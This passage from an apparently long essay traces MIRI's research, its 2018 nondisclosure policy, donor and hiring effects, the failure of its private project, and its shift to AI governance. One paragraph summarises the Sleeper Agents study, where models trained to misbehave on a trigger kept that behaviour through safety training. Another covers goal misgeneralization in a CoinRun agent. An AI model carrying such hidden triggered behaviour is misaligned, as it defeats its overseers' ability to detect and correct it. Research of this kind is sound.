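*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) stayed closer to MIRI's question. It studied the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world, which is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but nobody seemed to have analyzed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail even in a world where each observation copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never settles on the right prediction. An adversary has to choose those actions, though, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in worlds without randomness.

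Their references do not include *Embedded Agency*. Lack of peer review can't explain the omission, since they cite Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post on decision theory and a 2021 forum post by Vanessa Kosoy. They also discuss MIRI's papers on reflective oracles at some length. Those papers and Kosoy's post contain formal theories, while *Embedded Agency* mainly describes unsolved problems, so it may be a good introduction but give a mathematician little to cite.

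### Machine learning papers on learned goals

Two papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, took up different parts of the other work. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments much like the maze with red doors. In one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

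Langosco and colleagues defined the failure by what the agent did, so they could test for it without understanding the network's internal workings. They did not show that the agent was searching through plans, so it may not have been a mesa-optimizer. Some of them had earlier posted results on the Alignment Forum, so the idea reached the conference partly through the forum's readers.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues wanted to explain how transformers, the networks behind modern language models, can learn from examples in their input without further training. They showed that one layer of a simplified transformer can perform a step of gradient descent on those examples, and that networks trained on simple prediction tasks came to do something very similar. They called these networks mesa-optimizers, but the networks were only reducing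 prediction errors, and the paper was not about systems that plan to achieve the wrong goal.

Hubinger pursued the more worrying part of the hypothesis at the AI company Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team, according to MATS's *Evan Hubinger*. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 preprint, he and his colleagues trained language models to behave badly in response to a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. This was evidence that deception could survive safety training once it existed, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

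### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next large project was a mathematical theory of time and causation. *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, introduces it with the example of chess. Your guess about my next move affects your move, which affects mine. Garrabrant wanted to describe such dependencies without first assuming what a belief or an agent is.

A simple case is a pair of coin tosses, which has four possible outcomes. Knowing how each coin landed determines the outcome, so the two coins are the *factors* of the set of outcomes. Garrabrant defines the *history* of a question about the outcome as the smallest set of factors needed to answer it. The history of "did the first coin land heads?" contains only the first coin, while the history of "do the coins match?" contains both. One question comes before another if its history is part of the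 other's, so the question about the first coin comes before the question about matching, even though the example includes no information about time. Two questions are independent if their histories share no factors. In the standard approach to causation, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a researcher starts with a given list of variables and works out which affect which. Garrabrant also wanted to infer what the variables should be.

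The theory has led to further technical work, but no refereed paper had appeared by January 2025. dblp then listed Garrabrant's 2021 paper and a follow-up with five co-authors, *Factored space models*, as preprints. The follow-up was only about a month old, so its preprint status means little, but the 2021 paper had been out for more than three years.

Garrabrant had shown he could publish in academic venues, with papers at three conferences in 2016 and 2017, including a leading one on algorithms. After that, the same bibliography lists only preprints and one journal article, on a counting problem he had first written about in 2010. This record fits a decision to stop submitting better than a run of rejections, though he may have had rejections that nobody reported.

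### Was peer review the obstacle?

A paper on learned optimization appeared at a leading conference within three years, while Lewandowski and colleagues' paper came about seven years after the first posts on embedded agency. These are only examples, and there may be earlier refereed work on embedded agency. Citation totals would cover more work, but Riedel and Deibel warn that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper.

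Still, the ICML papers show that a MIRI idea could reach machine learning researchers, who regularly read and cite preprints, without a referee's approval. Peer review was also not enough to make an idea popular. The grain of truth paper appeared at UAI in 2016, and nine years later Wyeth and Hutter described its approach to embedded agents as "perhaps underappreciated". *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in one of the best philosophy journals, but few philosophers took up its theory.

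The subject probably mattered more. Someone who already trains agents to play video games can move a coin in the game and observe the result. The $5 and $10 problem concerns an agent that acts on proofs about its own source code, and hardly anyone builds such agents. Hubinger and colleagues also wrote about gradient descent and neural networks, which their readers used every day.

But the two works differ in other ways. One introduced a single new concept, while the other surveyed a whole agenda. "Risks from Learned Optimization" was written mostly by people who were not MIRI staff, and Hubinger deliberately worked with other institutions. Any of these differences could have helped, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

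Peer review may also have mattered more for *Embedded Agency*, because its questions belong partly to philosophy and logic. A referee would probably have asked Demski and Garrabrant to pick one problem and connect it to the existing literature, as the short version of *Logical Induction* did for TARK. An unrefereed paper's success among machine learning researchers is weak evidence that philosophers would have read *Embedded Agency*.

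## What followed from nondisclosure, 2018 to 2026

When MIRI made most of its research private in November 2018, it became the first organization in its field to stop publishing all its findings openly, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI also expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns.

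MIRI had predicted that nondisclosure would make recruiting harder, reduce the feedback it got and leave its donors less able to judge its work. In return, Soares expected its research to go faster.

### Donors who could not read the research

Ben Hoskin was the kind of donor MIRI had in mind. He had donated to it for many years, and since 2016 he had published a yearly review, under the name Larks, comparing AI safety organizations' research with their budgets.

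Hoskin had trouble judging MIRI even before it adopted nondisclosure by default. When he asked for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed him to posts on its public forum. He thought they looked interesting but treated them as work in progress and decided to wait for the papers. He wanted papers, peer-reviewed or not, because he thought outsiders would otherwise find the research extremely hard to evaluate. By papers alone, 2017 looked like a poor year for MIRI. Part of his difficulty therefore came from MIRI's habit of leaving results in public forum posts.

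In December 2018 Hoskin wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with a few exceptions such as *Embedded Agency*. He thought that donors who refused to fund secret research would give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. But he also thought that donors who funded it on trust might be supporting a group that had failed to produce anything, or one whose members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

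Hoskin considered several solutions. Donors could limit their funding of secret research to people whose moral code they knew and trusted, but he did not think this described MIRI or many other organizations. Large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to small ones. He wrote that if MIRI was doing this, it had kept that secret from him. He also wondered whether staff could be relied on to leak evidence of wrongdoing but not dangerous ideas.

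He concluded that he could not donate to MIRI "in good faith" that year because of the lack of disclosure. He also cited its already large budget and reserves. He gave to two other research groups instead, and made the same decision about MIRI in 2019.

Hoskin also knew of a result that the institute had withheld in 2010 for similar reasons. As far as he knew, it had never released the result, and he thought its staff might have forgotten it. This is only one case, but it weakens the argument that secrecy is the cautious choice because MIRI can always publish later. Publishing later requires someone to remember the result and find time to review it.

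One LessWrong commenter thought Hoskin was too worried, because hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. According to the commenter, most of academia and industry had no interest in it, and the few outsiders who engaged, such as Christiano and Dai, mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. Another reader offered a good counterexample, the grant that *Logical Induction* had helped win. The first commenter accepted it and hoped MIRI would write up at least a few clear results over the next few years.

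The same commenter worried about planning around MIRI for five years and then learning that its staff had "increasingly realised this research is doomed". MIRI's annual progress reports were the main protection against this. Hoskin gave them little weight because he thought differences in how well organizations say they are doing mostly reflect how optimistic or "salesy" they are. MIRI had just reported slower progress than it expected, which a group trying to impress donors would have had reason to omit, and it reported much worse news a year later.

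A researcher whose work MIRI funded raised a different objection, arguing that donors could judge an organization by its public output whether or not it also had private output, just as they can judge a charity by its results without objecting to its overheads. This is fair, but it doesn't help MIRI much, because the public work then had to justify all of MIRI's spending. By Hoskin's figures, that spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019.

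### Why MIRI could afford to lose them

MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12 percent less than in 2017, and had 16 percent fewer donors. Its nondisclosure policy probably did not cause the fall in income. MIRI did not announce the policy until late November, and it reported that cryptocurrency donations had dropped by $1.2 million, which is more than the total fall.

Open Philanthropy then increased its support. In February 2019 it added a two-year grant to the one it had made in 2017, and topped up the new grant that November. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the amount as $2,652,500. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy granted a further $7,703,750, also over two years. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, about 60 percent of its expected budget and three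 and a half times the yearly amount of the 2017 grant.

About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and found the money elsewhere, so MIRI received the same amount.

These grants provide little evidence about the quality of the private research. In explaining the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups. It set the amount by combining the judgments of the members of a committee on effective altruism support. It had given the same explanation in 2019.

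MIRI came to depend much more on Open Philanthropy, which provided about $1.4 million of the $5.1 million that MIRI raised in 2018. By December 2020, it had provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI had received that year, partly because MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020. After large cryptocurrency donations in 2021, Hoskin estimated that MIRI had around $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for about five years.

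As MIRI had expected, secrecy made its work harder for donors to judge, and MIRI lost at least one longtime supporter as a result. But a few large gifts more than made up for the loss, and MIRI did not need another fundraiser until 2025.

### Hiring and life inside

By the time of its review of 2018, MIRI had added three of the ten research staff it wanted to add by the end of 2019. It thought it would most likely add six to eight by then.

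The shortfall came despite active recruiting. In 2018 MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists curious about AI risk. One participant joined the staff that year, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining. MIRI hosted nine research interns and raised their pay to compete with other employers. It also helped run a summer program that received more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before. Many people were therefore interested in working on MIRI's problems, although most applied before they could have known about the nondisclosure policy.

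In November 2019, MIRI researcher Buck Shlegeris invited questions online and described some of the work. He spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, and the rest on private research, which he described as "thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math". He warned readers that he could not answer many questions about the research, but told them to ask anyway because "this is my problem, not yours". MIRI may have told serious candidates more in private, but programmers deciding whether to apply had little public information about the work, even from the person who conducted most of the technical interviews for its engineering jobs.

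Shlegeris also wondered how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts will think any given research direction is misguided. Researchers usually deal with such disagreement by showing critics their results. Shlegeris could show his only to colleagues, whom MIRI had hired partly because they found its approach promising. But he said his judgment had improved a lot from spending time around people with good judgment, including at MIRI, so a closed group can evidently provide some useful criticism.

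### The private research "largely failed"

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new research "steady and significant" but much slower than it wanted, partly because writing software takes longer than people expect. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but said the concrete results had been disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

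Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in this search for an alternative to gradient descent to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

MIRI abandoned the research partly because Soares thought the researchers were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he expected alignment to be. He had also cited the need for haste in 2018, as a reason to keep research private.

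The failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails and MIRI might also have failed if it had published its work. But the "significant net speed-up" that Soares had predicted did not produce enough progress to save the project, and judging by MIRI's account of the failure, secrecy may have hurt the project in two ways.

One consequence of nondisclosure was that outsiders could not help work out what went wrong. A specialist might have found a flaw in the theory, or, if the theory was sound, another group might have implemented it better. Other researchers can learn from MIRI's general description of the project that one attempt to replace gradient descent did not work out, but not which ideas to avoid.

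Feedback inside MIRI may also have been too slow. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of the researchers moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked together in small groups. According to MIRI, this gave them faster feedback and led them to concentrate more on experiments that could settle a disagreement and to change direction more often. The biggest change was away from the research begun in 2017. MIRI's account fits Soares's view that small groups away from distractions think well. It also suggests that before 2020 the researchers had not been testing their main assumptions as quickly as they could.

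MIRI had feared that publishing its research would help others advance AI capabilities. Since Soares and Yudkowsky could not make the approach work in more than three years, rival developers probably would not have found it an easy route to more powerful AI. Someone might still have found a use for part of it, though, and MIRI could not have known in 2018 that the project would fail.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the research and looking for "new angles of attack". Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments. According to Hoskin's review a year later, most of the engineers had gone. The hiring drive that MIRI began in 2017 had been mainly for this project, so the project's failure undid much of the drive's work. Hoskin wrote that his opinion of MIRI had hardly changed, because he had never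 given it much credit for research he could not read.

### What MIRI still published

The new research directions were MIRI's largest effort but not its only one. A staff member told a confused reader that MIRI was still working on agent foundations and was cutting back only the project begun in 2017. Most of MIRI's work outside the new directions was also private by default, and MIRI warned that its published work was not representative of its research as a whole.

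In 2020 MIRI considered Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames one of the two most interesting public projects. In the usual model, an agent and its environment are separate, last through time, and exchange information through fixed inputs and outputs. Garrabrant wanted to derive these features from how someone divides up a situation, so that the same situation could contain different agents depending on the division. This continued the work of *Embedded Agency*, since an agent that is part of its world has no obvious boundary.

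The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and changes their probabilities as evidence arrives. The method can go wrong if the truth is not on the list, and an agent smaller than its world can hardly list every possibility. Kosoy and Appel developed a way to reason in this situation and hoped to apply it to decision theory and several other problems.

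One paper, Kosoy and Appel's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. It seems to have grown out of *Optimal Predictors*, the unfinished draft that divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. If so, the draft became good enough for a journal after about four years of revision. The nondisclosure policy had not stopped MIRI's researchers from using academic venues for their public work.

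### The return to public argument

After the failure, Soares and Yudkowsky spent more of their time explaining their views. In 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations, including a long one in which Yudkowsky described how badly he thought things were going. In another, he and Christiano argued about whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually, and tried to find predictions they disagreed on. Hoskin enjoyed the exchange but thought they sometimes struggled to identify why they disagreed.

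Publishing conversations took much less work than writing papers. It also gave MIRI some of the outside criticism it had been missing, although the conversations were about the future of AI in general, not its private research.

Late in 2021 Soares also announced prizes for a new kind of training data, long accounts of role-playing games in which the person running the game writes down every thought behind what happens next. The project was public, needed outsiders' help, and concerned existing machine learning systems, which MIRI had spent three years trying to avoid.

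In 2022 MIRI released a draft that Yudkowsky had written in 2017. A staff member explained that some of his colleagues had wanted to publish it for years but had never managed a revision they were happy with. Eventually he suggested releasing it almost unedited, with reminders of its age. The delay came from high standards and lack of time, not from fear that the draft was dangerous.

The same staff member said that MIRI was making a general push to share its thinking, for two reasons. MIRI was less sure which research would help, so it saw more value in a large community that could think clearly about the problem. Soares and Yudkowsky also had fewer better uses for their time, because they were no longer concentrating on their own research. The first reason is nearly the reverse of Soares's view that new concepts usually come from small groups. The second supports what he had said in 2018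 about the time it takes to explain ideas to outsiders.

The staff member now wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches. Much of the field could then move to whichever worked best, but researchers can make that move only if they tell each other what they have tried.

### From research to policy

At the start of 2024 Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced that MIRI had changed its priorities in 2023. Its first priority was now to persuade governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Public communication in support of that goal came second, and research came third. Bourgon thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment soon enough unless governments gave it more time.

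MIRI had become more pessimistic about research and more optimistic about politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll in the fall of 2023, most of its researchers expected AGI within ten years. Meanwhile, an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario.

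One colleague dissented in a note to Bourgon's announcement, agreeing that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but arguing that research was its greater strength. The colleague thought MIRI should do technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and try to build "more of an academic/research consensus" about the risks. They expected arguments backed by good evidence to have more effect on government advisers and the heads of AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

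One reader raised the old question about journals again, asking how MIRI could hope to convince decision-makers by posting on LessWrong instead of writing for journals or the press. Another answered that nobody can publish in a journal on demand. A friendly journalist might get an article out within weeks, they said, but academic publication takes ten to a hundred times as long, and forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often by word of mouth.

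A third reader objected that MIRI had held its views for decades and could have published them in journals long before. This objection is strong for MIRI's basic case but weaker for comments on current events, which a journal would print too late to be useful. The reader also argued that expert referees are better than a crowd of forum users at telling a true argument from one that only sounds convincing. If so, MIRI had more to gain from referees than in 2011, because it was now asking people outside its own circle to trust its conclusions.

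In 2021 and 2022, MIRI gave only small-scale support to its agent foundations work and the projects begun in 2017. By late 2025 it described itself as having a communications team and a governance team, along with "a small amount" of technical alignment research. The kind of mathematics it had published between 2014 and 2018 was no longer a main activity.

### Governance papers and a bestselling book

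The governance team's work was public and had a different audience. Its researchers asked, for example, whether anyone could monitor the computing power companies use to develop the most advanced AI, and what an international halt would involve. They published a research agenda in 2025 and explored parts of it in several papers. They also drafted a treaty with Soares, Yudkowsky and others. MIRI put it on a website for Soares and Yudkowsky's new book, and the team then developed it into a fuller draft of an international agreement.

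The team also took its work to officials. It answered governments' requests for comment and joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025. Late in 2025, Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and the researcher Aaron Scher was invited to speak to scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General about verifying that countries comply with an AI agreement. MIRI said that people in government and at think tanks found the team's papers useful. These readers can act on a paper without a journal having accepted it. MIRI's earlier fear that publishing would help capabilities research also hardly applies to a draft treaty.

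In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and millions of people watched interviews with its authors. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. According to MIRI, members of Congress told its staff that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to be confident about the book's effect.

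Some reviewers were critical. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk Magazine*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She objected that Yudkowsky had formed his views when he expected people to write AI programs by hand, and had reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which work very differently. Developers train the most advanced systems on human writing, so these systems might absorb human values from it.

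A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on how people build AI. The employee said it would be very hard to give the right goals to any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence, and that neural networks make this harder because nobody designs their inner workings. The employee added that Yudkowsky and Soares had addressed the point about human writing at length in the book's online supplement.

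This explains how their conclusion could survive a change in technology. But another reader pointed out that the book's claim is much narrower than "alignment is hard". An unsafe AI might kill nobody, or might find it worthwhile to bargain with people. To rule out such outcomes, the reader argued, MIRI needs to show in detail how real systems work. Referees had similarly asked MIRI's mathematicians for concrete examples.

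### The 2025 complaint about undisclosed work

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million in reserve. It wanted to raise $6 million, including up to $1.6 million in matching funds, so that it would have enough for two years. MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded its research would also fund communications and policy.

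One reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced in recent years and what it had cost. The reader understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work because it might be dangerous, and wrote that this might be reasonable for an organization with a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The reader suggested that MIRI could at least say what its less dangerous projects had been and, for the others, give the hours worked, the general type of project and whether anyone was still working on it.

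A MIRI employee replied that this gave too much weight to secrecy. The employee said MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" out of concern about speeding up AI, but published no complete list of outputs and budgets for a different reason. It wanted the freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. Some donors accept this, but the employee thought those who want to pay for a specific product should give less to MIRI.

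The employee did not say whether the policy was still in force. Hoskin had reported in December 2021 that MIRI was continuing it and that most of MIRI's work was not public. By 2025 the policy mattered much less, because the book and the governance papers were meant for as many readers as possible.

The reader objected that other charities also change direction often but still explain their record to donors, and asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI knew. The employee's personal opinion was that the agent foundations team and the book had been clear successes, while a large research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". This may have been the project that Soares gave up on in December 2020, though the dates do not quite match.

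The employee's candor about the failure is to MIRI's credit. But the answer is worse for MIRI than an appeal to danger would have been, because danger is a reason not to describe a project. The employee said that MIRI mainly wanted flexibility, which it could have kept while answering the reader's questions about hours, costs and types of project. Hoskin had faced the same problem in 2018, when he could not tell a group with valuable secrets from one that had produced nothing. MIRI has since answered that question for its largest private project, at least.
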